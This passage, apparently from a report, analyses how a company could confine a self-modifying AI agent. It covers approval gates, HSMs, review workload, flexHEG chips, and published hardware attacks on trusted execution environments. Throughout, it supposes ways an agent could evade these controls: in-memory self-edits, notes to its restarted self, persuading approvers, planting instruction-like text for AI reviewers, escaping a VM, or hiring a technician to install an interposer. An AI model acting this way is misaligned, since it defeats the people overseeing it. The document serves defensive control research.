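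Suppose the agent skips the gate and writes its 60 lines directly into the harness folder. At the next start, the loader finds a hash that isn't in the manifest and stops. If the agent replaces the loader as well, the machine's measurement changes, so the key service does not release the key and the weights stay encrypted. The counter would prevent the agent from reinstalling version 41.

An agent that changes its own program in memory is harder to stop. Nothing checks the files again until the machine restarts, and the machine already has the key to the weights. Restarting every night from the approved files would limit such a change to a day. It wouldn't undo anything the agent had done before the restart, and the change could return if the agent had left instructions in its notes for the restarted agent. The company could require approval for each note, but it would then have far more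 changes to approve.

### What an HSM guarantees

An HSM keeps its key inside and signs only when its owners' rules are met, so an agent with full control of the company's network could send it requests but could not sign versions elsewhere. But the HSM receives only a hash of the software and the approvers' signatures, and if the signatures are valid it signs, even if the harness is dangerous. An agent that persuades three approvers therefore doesn't need to attack the device. Changing the approval rule or the list of approvers should take at least as many approvals as releasing a version. Otherwise, one administrator could change "3 of 5" to "1 of 5", and a single person could then approve a release. A backup HSM that holds a copy of the key needs equally strict rules, or it could be used to bypass the first.

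Buyers usually judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. The US standards agency NIST defines four levels of increasing security, which cover authentication, physical security and self-tests, among other things. According to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the consultancy Corsec, level 1 requires at least one approved algorithm and production-grade components. Level 2 adds role-based authentication, as well as seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 requires identity-based authentication, and the device must detect and respond to tampering. Level 4 has the strictest physical requirements.

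A device that recognises only the role of approver can't tell whether three people have logged in or one person has logged in three times. If the company relies on the HSM's own logins to count approvals, it therefore needs an HSM certified to at least level 3. Most certified HSMs are level 3. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a national intelligence agency could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

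NIST plans to move certificates for the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list after 21 September 2026, so a company buying a new HSM should look for FIPS 140-3. Certification under either standard covers the device but not the owner's approval rules.

### A thousand changes a day

The gate depends on people reading what they sign. The number of full-time reviewers it needs is

R = c × t × a / h

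where c is the number of proposed changes per day, t is the time one reviewer spends on a change, a is the number of approvers who read each change, and h is the length of a working day. With 1,000 changes, half an hour each, one approver per change and an eight-hour day, R is 62.5, so the company needs 63 reviewers who do nothing else. If three approvers read each change, it needs 188. An agent also works at weekends. With one approver per change and a 40-hour week, seven days of proposals would take 88 people.

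A thousand changes a day is hypothetical, but a company running many agents could plausibly reach it. Half an hour is a short time to review a change to security code, and reviewers under that pressure would probably start approving changes without reading them.

The company could reduce the number of signatures by batching a day's edits into one release, which the approvers would sign once. The reading time would fall only if later edits replaced earlier ones. If the combined change took a tenth as long to read as the separate edits, seven reviewers would be enough. But the agent would improve only once a day, and a harmful line would be easier to miss in a long document.

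Reading a random sample of changes takes even less work, but it suits this problem badly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that testing one in every 1,000 finished chips would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips. Sampling is useful if an attacker needs many bad chips, but a self-modifying agent may need only one bad edit. Reviewers who read a random 5% of the changes have at most a 5% chance of seeing it.

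Sorting changes by risk is more promising. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 changes are minor and need only automated tests. One reviewer spends half an hour on each of another 90, and three reviewers spend two hours each on each of the 10 most serious. The total is 105 hours of review, which requires 14 reviewers. Ganesan's Infinity Machine does a simple version of this sorting, with a gate that sends changes with unusually large gains to a person.

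The sorting has to depend on facts the gate can check, such as which files an edit touches or whether it opens a network connection. If it depended on the agent's description, the agent could call everything minor. The gate also has to consider edits together, because an agent could divide a serious change into several small ones. Even then, changes that look harmless can matter, such as the programming notes in Shao and colleagues' experiment, which most sorting rules would class as minor.

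### Letting another model review the changes

The company could have a second AI model read all 1,000 changes and pass on only the suspicious ones. If it flagged 5%, four reviewers could handle them. How safe this is depends on what the model misses. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs in its retrospective analysis, and those were ordinary bugs that nobody had written to escape detection.

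Automated review also weakens the claim that the gate is independent of the agent. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful edits, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one harmful edit in 1,000. Three copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so together they might miss nearly 10%. If the agent runs on that model too, the reviewer may accept the agent's arguments for the same reasons the agent did. The agent can also learn from past decisions which edits pass, or include text in an edit that the reviewer mistakes for an instruction.

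The HSM can't detect any of this, because it can't distinguish an approver's key held by a person from one held by a program. If the company gave two of its five keys to automated reviewers, a "3 of 5" rule would let a change through with only one person's approval. If the agent helps train the next reviewer, the system is partly approving its own changes. The reviewer's weights and prompts should therefore be among the frozen parts, and only people should approve changes to them.

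One compromise is to let automated reviewers reject changes but never approve them, so that people still read every change that takes effect. The saving is modest. If the automated reviewers rejected 40% of the proposals, the company would still need 38 human reviewers.

Automated review is more useful after a change has been approved. Petrie and Aarne suggest having a language model examine records of AI chips' activity, and rechecking old records whenever a better model becomes available. A company that keeps every approved version could review its edits the same way. It would find some mistakes too late, but an agent or employee trying to hide a harmful change would have to get it past later models as well as the current one.

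### Chips whose rules several parties control

The company owns the HSM, the loader and the machines, so a regulator has to trust it not to replace all three. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a design that would build the rules into the AI chips and let several parties control them. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their work.

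A flexHEG device adds two components to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor, ideally with a public design, that sits between the chip and everything else. It can monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, sign statements about them, and stop the chip if it breaks a rule. A rule could, for example, require safety tests for any model whose training exceeds a set amount of computation. The secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If somebody tries to open it, it erases the processors' secret keys and may also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing many tiny fuses.

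The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and all of them have to sign a rule change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. The chip then locks until its owner installs a newer version, so nobody can keep the old rules by ignoring an update. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones, which prevents one state from shutting down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

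The extension creates a loophole if it needs too few signatures. All the approvers might agree on stricter rules, and then a few could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider raising the number of signatures, but with only three approvers, any two could then threaten to withhold an extension and make demands of the third. It would also help if chips attested which rules they were running, although an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Each approver's key could also be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research. A public log might also help if chips accepted only extensions with proof that they had been logged.

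Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. This would protect owners from abusive new restrictions but prevent the approvers from tightening the rules after discovering a new danger.

The design has some gaps when applied to self-modification. The guarantee processor monitors an AI chip, but a harness usually runs on an ordinary processor, so a harness edit would reach the AI chip only as different input. A rule about training could cover weight updates, but updates like SEAL's need very little computation. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning, while breaking rules on large training runs would take many. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip can't determine how people will use its results. A model searching for security flaws performs much the same computation whether somebody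 plans to repair or exploit them.

The technology is also far from ready. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentator's blog post, reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024 and mentions about $4 million in funding. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use, which falls far short of enforcing rules on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates flexHEG verification as technically plausible but still needing research and development. It calls multiparty control of training runs speculative and says no prototype exists.

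It is also uncertain how much these protections would slow a chip down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. Ansari replies, in effect, that encryption is only part of the overhead, and that nobody has published an analysis of how much a chip slows down when all its traffic passes through a guarantee processor. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving an opening for an attacker.

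Petrie and Aarne describe a project costing $10 million to $100 million that could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit existing machines easily. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older ones in frontier AI development. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want governments to back a dedicated research programme. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even then, existing chips would run for years with few or no guarantees.

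In the meantime, a regulator could ask to hold one of the keys the company uses to authorise changes. The HSM would have to require the regulator's signature on every release, because if any three of five approvers were enough, the others could approve a change without the regulator. The regulator could then block any version on machines that run only signed releases, but the company could still run an unapproved copy on chips the regulator didn't know about.

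## How the hardware has been broken, and by whom it could be

The company's approval gate, loader and version counter all depend on hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken. They have read protected memory, forged attestation reports and turned back counters that should only go up. Some of these attacks need a circuit board and a few minutes beside the server, while others need only control of its hypervisor. An AI agent can't plug in a circuit board, but the company's technicians can, so how much an attack matters depends on who the attacker is.

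Two early attacks targeted Intel's SGX. Foreshadow (2018) exploited the way processors compute ahead on guesses to read the contents of enclaves, including keys that sign attestation reports. Plundervolt (2019) used software to lower the processor's voltage until calculations inside an enclave produced errors. Intel countered both with updates to chips already in use, but no update can fully repair the flaws behind the memory attacks published since 2025.

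### Listening to the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on separate modules, connected to the processor by wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot. A TEE encrypts its data before they reach the bus, so an interposer can capture only the encrypted data, or ciphertext. This protection depends on the assumption that an observer can learn nothing useful from the ciphertext.

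This assumption fails on Intel's and AMD's server chips because their encryption is deterministic. The same value written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If the gate stores each decision at one address, "approved" might always appear on the bus as 9F and "rejected" as 3C. Somebody who watches the bus and knows the outcome of one decision can recognise all the later ones without decrypting anything. Repeated ciphertexts can also reveal a signing key while a program is using it.

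WireTap, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in 2025, exploited such repeats on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. The researchers extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

In October 2025 members of the same team extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) again spent under $1,000 and used tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They took attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own service rated fully up to date, and signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips with ciphertext hiding switched on. Ciphertext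 hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the bus directly.

Besides using an interposer, the attacker has to compromise the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. That would be difficult for a burglar, but the server's owner already controls the kernel.

### Changing what memory returns

Battering RAM, also from 2025, changes what the processor reads, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. Its interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations under the attacker's control, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build the device, puts its cost at less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack works against SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on DDR4 systems. It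 also bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued the year before in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team.

DDR5 rules out that kind of redirection, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that drops writes instead. When the processor stores a new value, the interposer causes the memory module to discard it without the processor detecting the loss. The old value remains in memory and still decrypts correctly. The processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that it is fresh, meaning that it holds the latest version written.

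Suppose the company dismisses an approver and the gate deletes that person's key from its list. If the write that deletes the key is lost, the gate keeps accepting the dismissed approver's signatures.

The researchers attacked a more powerful target, the protected page tables of Intel's TDX. In TDX's default mode, they switched another user's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and then restored the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the victim's attestation status did not change. A stricter, optional mode would prevent this, but in either mode an attacker could start a virtual machine with a back door and give it the launch measurement of a trusted one. The company could use this to run a gate that approves everything while showing the regulator a valid report for the genuine gate.

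*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read data. The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159, not counting research and assembly. An attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer and does everything else in software.

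### Why vendors leave physical attacks out

Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM, and pointed to a 2021 publication in which it had said so. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel repeated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

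One reason for the exclusion is the overhead of protecting a large memory against replay. SGX on personal computers did provide this protection, but Chuang and colleagues explain that it covered at most 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to encrypt up to a terabyte on servers. To detect replay, the processor needs a trusted record of the latest version of every block of memory. A terabyte contains about 16 billion 64-byte blocks, so storing an 8-byte version number for each would take up 125 gigabytes. A processor can't hold that much internally, so the version numbers would have to be stored in the same exposed memory and protected too. Each read would then require further reads to check it.

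The other reason is that data centres have guards, locks and cameras. Intel and AMD designed server TEEs assuming that the operator handles physical security. This is sensible for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears a software intrusion or a curious administrator. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing promises protection from the cloud provider itself. They list technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and law enforcement that compels access as ways an interposer could get into a server.

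The Confidential Computing Consortium includes eavesdropping on the memory bus among the attacks in its scope, so a buyer who relied on that scope would expect more protection than Intel and AMD offer.

The exclusion matters little to a company guarding against its own agent, but it leaves a regulator unprotected against the company. The regulator could require the gate to run in somebody else's data centre, or could inspect and seal the machines. Either would help, but the regulator would then rely on guards and seals as well as the chip.

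### One leaked key and every other machine

On Intel's chips, an enclave signed by Intel holds a certification key and uses it to certify the machine's attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted that certification key, used it to certify attestation keys of their own, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked without a TEE. A forged report still identifies the chip that the certification key came from, but the software it describes could be running on any computer, or not running at all.

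A regulator who accepts every genuine, up-to-date Intel chip is therefore relying on the worst-guarded one. Let p be the probability that somebody has stolen a given chip's key, and N the number of chips the regulator accepts. If thefts are independent, the probability that at least one usable key has leaked is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100,000 and the regulator accepts a million chips, this probability is more than 99.99%. If the regulator accepts only 20 named chips, the probability falls to about 0.02%.

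Intel recommends something similar, saying that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE projects have begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only those known to be in secure places. But a list of 20 chips gives little protection against the company, which owns all 20 and needs to steal a key from only one.

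A leak does even more damage when many machines share a key. The blockchain network Secret, which hides the data in its contracts, gives every validating computer the same master key inside an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data, without forging an attestation report. The key service in the example has a similar weakness, because an attacker with one forged report could get the decryption key for the weights and, with the encrypted files, run the model anywhere. The service should check which machine sent the request as well as what software the report lists.

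TEE.fail also undermined attestation for GPUs, although it extracted no key from one. The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own and passed Nvidia's check while running a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection. The CPU's report is supposed to show that the GPU works for a protected virtual machine. Once somebody can forge the CPU's report, a valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, but not that the model is running on it.

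### Attacks by the host's own software

A malicious host can also attack without opening the server. Several such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP appeared in 2026, and AMD treats them very differently from interposer attacks because SEV-SNP is meant to keep out a malicious host.

When the machine starts, a security processor on the chip fills in the reverse mapping table, SEV-SNP's record of page owners. Its writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. In an ordinary server, the firmware and hypervisor are trusted to configure this network. SEV-SNP is designed to treat both as untrusted, but XCA, a research project on such attacks, found that both could still reconfigure the network, which the security processor relied on to deliver its writes to the right place.

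Fabricked discarded those writes, so the table stayed partly empty, but the machine still reported a successful start. The host could then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says that the attack worked every time and needed neither physical access nor code running inside the victim. The ETH Zurich team told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026, with patches for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips.

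Mior sent the writes to a device the attacker controlled. It gave the attacker much the same powers as Fabricked, but Fabricked's patch doesn't stop it. The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker has to control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The researchers tested only one Zen 5 processor but think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

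Skyfall exploits a different assumption, that the processor leaves none of a virtual machine's data where the host can find it. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used the attack to recover register contents and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test machine's kernel to make it pause at a convenient moment, but they say an attacker could use an existing technique instead. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack also reaches decrypted processor updates and memory reserved for the firmware, though it only reads data and doesn't change it.

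Fabricked and Mior are part of a longer series of attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already broken SEV-SNP on all three chip generations by attacking the same table. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) made the security processor work with out-of-date data, and needed only control of the hypervisor. BreakFAST redirected the security processor's writes to other components on the chip. The researchers who found these flaws think more are likely to turn up, because dozens of components share the network's configuration and nobody can test every combination.

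AMD's severity ratings can make these attacks look minor. AMD rated StackWarp, which affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, 4.6 out of 10. Yet The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how StackWarp lets a malicious host run code inside a confidential virtual machine and recover a private key from a single faulty signature. Such ratings are lower when the attacker needs administrator rights, which a malicious host has by definition.

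AMD's flaws give little reason to think Intel's chips are safer. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX or Arm's CCA, which don't use a security processor like AMD's as their root of trust. But according to XCA, researchers haven't fully studied whether Intel's and Arm's chips have flaws resembling BreakFAST. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel's and AMD's November advisories covered more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending.

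Patching a flaw doesn't establish whether earlier attestation reports were genuine. AMD and the researchers knew about Fabricked from August 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. A regulator who accepted a report in December 2025 couldn't have known that a malicious host could have forged it. The patch protects only later reports.

### A counter that can go back

The loader in the example refuses old versions of the harness because a protected counter only goes up. Many computers would keep such a counter in a firmware TPM, which runs as software on a security processor inside the main chip. The TPM has no permanent storage of its own, so it keeps its encrypted state in a flash chip on the motherboard. Nobody can read or edit that state outside the TPM, but somebody with access to the motherboard can save a copy and put it back later.

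In newer computers, the flash chip keeps its own counter, and a stored state that doesn't match it should be recognisable as old. The processor and the flash chip authenticate their messages about the counter with a secret key. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Hello Again* and found two serious flaws. AMD's chips request an increase in the counter but don't verify that it happened. Flash chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, reveal the secret key when an attacker disturbs their power supply. On two AMD desktops whose flash chips had no such counter, an attacker only had to restore an old copy of the stored state.

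The researchers demonstrated the effect on PINs. A TPM in Windows allows 32 wrong guesses and then, by default, one more every 10 minutes. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about 69 days, and trying all million six-digit PINs takes 19 years. The researchers could keep guessing by restoring the state from before the wrong guesses. They made 4.14 guesses a minute against Windows Hello, the login system, so a four-digit PIN takes at most 40 hours. Against BitLocker, which encrypts the disk, they made 34.1 guesses a minute, so a six-digit PIN takes at most about 20 days.

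Besides exposing a PIN, the attack could let someone roll back the company's version counter if it is kept in a firmware TPM. Restoring an old TPM state also restores the old counter, so the loader will accept a signed version with a known flaw. It would be safer for the key service, on another machine, to store the latest version number and withhold keys from anything older. The attack requires opening the computer, so an agent couldn't carry it out alone.

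In 2023, researchers who included members of the same Berlin group completely broke AMD's firmware TPM with about $200 of equipment and a few hours of physical access, as Sims recounts in *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability*.

When Werling and colleagues wrote their paper, no vendor had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. On 17 November AMD announced firmware fixes for release between November 2026 and February 2027, according to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026). AMD's list includes some EPYC server processors, so the flaw isn't confined to laptops. Intel said the research showed no vulnerability in an Intel component, according to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*. The key did leak from Winbond's chip, not an Intel component, but Intel's firmware sends that chip the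 same value at every start, so a key that leaks once stays useful. Microsoft is raising its recommended minimum for Hello PINs to six digits, which slows guessing but doesn't protect a version counter.

### What an update can repair

The table below groups the main attacks by the assumption that failed. The software attacks need no special equipment except where noted.

| Attack | Assumption that failed | What it exposed | Access and cost | Products | Reply or fix |
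|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Ciphertext reveals nothing useful | SGX attestation keys | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Ciphertext reveals nothing useful | Attestation and signing keys | Physical access and a compromised kernel, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5; also defeats Nvidia's GPU attestation | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
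| Battering RAM | An address always leads to the same memory | Protected memory, attestation keys | Physical access, under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope, but a stricter mode on newer Xeons helps |
| DDRop | Memory returns the latest value | Protected memory, forged TDX reports | One short visit and control of the host, $159 in parts | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | TDX's stricter mode blocks part of it |
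| Fabricked | The security processor's writes arrive | Protected memory, forged reports | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | SEV-SNP on Zen 3 to Zen 5 | AMD patches, April 2026 |
| Mior | The security processor's writes reach main memory | Protected memory, forged reports | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device | SEV-SNP, shown on Zen 5 | AMD firmware, August to December 2026 |
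| Skyfall | No protected data stay behind | Register contents, a disk key | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | AMD updates, August to November 2026 |
| TPM rollback on AMD | The counter went up | Old TPM state accepted as current | Physical access and a low-cost interposer | AMD firmware TPMs | AMD firmware, November 2026 to February 2027 |
| TPM rollback through Winbond | The flash chip keeps its key secret | Old TPM state accepted as current | Physical access and a low-cost interposer | Computers with the affected flash chips | Needs a new chip |

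If a chip follows the wrong rule, the manufacturer can usually change the rule. AMD could stop the host from rerouting the security processor's writes, and it can make its firmware check that a counter has gone up. Memory encryption is harder to change because it is built into the circuits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a correction to the processor's internal instructions) could alter it. The researchers expect attacks on the bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

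Winbond's flaw is also in the hardware, and according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, the only fix is to replace the flash chip. A flash chip is cheap, but a company with thousands of servers would have to find the affected ones and take them out of service. To get rid of deterministic memory encryption, it would have to replace the processors, once a manufacturer sold ones without it.

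### Which attacks an agent could use

An agent that controls only its own virtual machine can't carry out most of these attacks, because it can't touch the motherboard, reconfigure the processor's internal network or control the hypervisor. The next table compares this agent with one that controls the host and with the people who run the machine.

| Attacker | Memory-bus devices | Host attacks on SEV-SNP | TPM rollback |
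|---|---|---|---|
| An agent inside a virtual machine | No | Only after escaping to the host | No |
| An agent that controls the host | Only if a person installs the device | Yes, on unpatched machines, though Fabricked and Mior also need altered firmware | Only with a person's help |
| The operator's staff | Yes | Yes, on unpatched machines | Yes |

The top row is reassuring only while the agent stays in its virtual machine. Programs have escaped virtual machines before. In 2015, a flaw called VENOM in the virtual floppy-disk drive of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, could let a guest run code on the host. More recently, researchers at ETH Zurich developed an attack called VMScape. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* describes it as a practical version of Spectre, an older family of attacks on processors that run instructions early, based on guesses about what comes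 next. VMScape lets a malicious virtual machine read the host's data, which may include a password or key that would give it control.

An agent that escaped would still need a working attack on the TEE to alter the gate. Two barriers are much safer than one if they fail independently, but these two may not. A company that is three months late in updating its hypervisor is probably late with the processor's firmware too, so a machine where an escape works is also more likely to be vulnerable to Skyfall or Staleus.

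Many agents won't have to escape, because companies increasingly let AI agents administer computers, including the ones the agents run on. An agent that installs updates and restarts virtual machines may need administrator rights on the host, which would give it the same control as an attacker who runs the host. If it also manages firmware updates, it might meet the additional conditions for Fabricked and Mior, though the machine may reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed.

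The company can avoid much of this by running the gate on a separate physical server that the agent doesn't administer. The agent would then have to take over that server's hypervisor through the network before it could use any of the host attacks against the gate. Running both on one machine is cheaper, but then only the TEE protects the gate once the agent controls the host.

An agent with money or a plausible work order might also find a technician to install a DDRop interposer. The installation can be done in minutes, and software could do the rest. This requires more planning than a software attack and leaves a witness, so it seems less likely, but the hardware has no defence against it.

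The risk also depends on how good the agent is at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2026 that the models' measured cyber ability is rising. Results on test tasks don't translate directly into attacks on chips. XCA required working out how undocumented parts of AMD's processors behave, and a model that can break into a poorly defended network may be unable to do that. But an agent doesn't have to discover a flaw that someone else has already published. The code for Mior and DDRop has been released so that others can check the results. On an unpatched machine, an agent with control of the host would mainly have to adapt existing work, which is much easier than original research.

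### Whether defenders get there first

AMD and Intel can also use models that can find flaws, and they have an advantage because they have the chip designs, which an outsider has to reconstruct. An automated search could also test more of the Infinity Fabric's possible configurations than people can. Companies already look for flaws in each other's chips. In 2025 Google found that AMD's check on microcode updates used an insecure hash, as Unmitigated Risk records, and Google researchers also worked on Skyfall and DDRop.

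Disclosure often helps defenders too, because the research teams behind these attacks told the manufacturers before they told the public. AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. A company that installed updates promptly would therefore have been better protected on the day of publication than a reader of the headlines would have thought, although the remaining firmware for Mior wasn't due to reach server makers until December.

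This argument is fairly convincing for flaws that updates can fix, as long as the company installs the updates quickly and doesn't leave that job to the agent it is trying to confine. The company has to update every machine, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. The argument is much weaker for flaws in the circuits, because finding them early doesn't repair chips that customers already own. Winbond has known about the weakness in its flash chips since January 2025 and has not committed to a fix or a date.

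## Requiring a proof before a change is accepted

Even if the hardware protections work, the company still needs a way to decide which changes to accept. People can't carefully read a thousand changes a day, and a second AI model reviewing them may make the same mistakes as the agent. The company could instead require the agent to prove mathematically that each change preserves a stated property, for instance that the new harness writes only to the proposals folder. A small program called a proof checker would test each proof, and the approval gate would refuse any change without a valid one. The checker would never change, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect it from the agent.

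### Code that carries its own proof

George Necula introduced this division of labour in 1997 as proof-carrying code. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only its own area of memory. The program's author sends it with a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof must show and checks that it does, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still follows the policy.

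Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, 8,051 is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, but someone who didn't know the factors might have to try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83.

Proofs about programs work in a similar way. Suppose a loop in the harness writes entries to a table with 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99. To prove that the loop never writes outside the table, the agent has to find a statement that stays true on every pass. In this case, the statement is that the slot number i is between 0 and 100. The checker only has to confirm that i starts at 0, that each pass writes to slot i and then adds one to i, and that the loop stops when i reaches 100. It doesn't have to run the loop or find the statement itself.

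The agent can use any method to look for a proof, including another AI model, because the checker rejects a faulty proof wherever it came from. But the checker is part of the trusted computing base, so if it has a flaw, it could accept a faulty proof.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber applied proofs to self-modification in *Goedel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. Part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The proof therefore has to account for better rewrites the machine might find if it kept searching.

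Such a machine may change almost any part of itself, including its axioms. It may change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one, and in some circumstances it may delete its proof searcher. The company's gate would be much more restrictive because the checker and the stated properties would stay fixed.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had yet implemented the Gödel machine. The original design goes through theorems one by one until it finds one that justifies a rewrite, which could take impractically long. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that the main difficulty is adequately modeling a complex learning system and then proving something about it, rather than handling uncertainty, since the axioms can include probabilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proofs with tests because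 of this difficulty.

The company can ask for a much easier proof, such as one showing that an edit leaves the log files alone. For this, the agent has to reason about only one piece of code, not about everything that might follow from the edit.

### Two designs from 2026

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. A person decides what the agent may do, such as which folders it may change and which websites it may contact. The harness turns each permission into a token, and any tool that accesses files or the network needs the matching token.

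The agent can extend the harness by writing new tools, but it can't gain new permissions this way. Each tool has to declare the kinds of access it uses, and Lean rejects a tool whose code uses any others. For instance, a tool that counts unfinished tasks in a folder could declare that it only reads files. If its code also fetched a web page, it wouldn't compile.

Eisenach and colleagues prove, among other things, that an agent can't grant permissions to itself and that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders. Each theorem covers a single check. The researchers argue that the checks together confine a malicious tool, and they test part of this claim but don't prove it. They also have to trust Lean's compiler, six small files of C code and the Linux kernel. An agent that took over the kernel could bypass the checks even though the theorems would still be true.

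If an agent edits L3M's source code and breaks one of the theorems, the new version doesn't compile. But the agent could change the theorem so that the new version does compile. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want somebody other than the agent to hold the specification. The company could keep the approved theorems inside the gate's TEE and check every edit against those copies.

The researchers measured how much the restrictions reduced performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They gave each agent three attempts per task and used the same model throughout. The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks when it had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or limit in advance, and 41.7% when it could also run shell commands without review. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%. L3M's developers hadn't tuned it, which may explain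 part of its gap to Claude Code. The tools that agents wrote for themselves added 2.7 percentage points, or one task out of 37.

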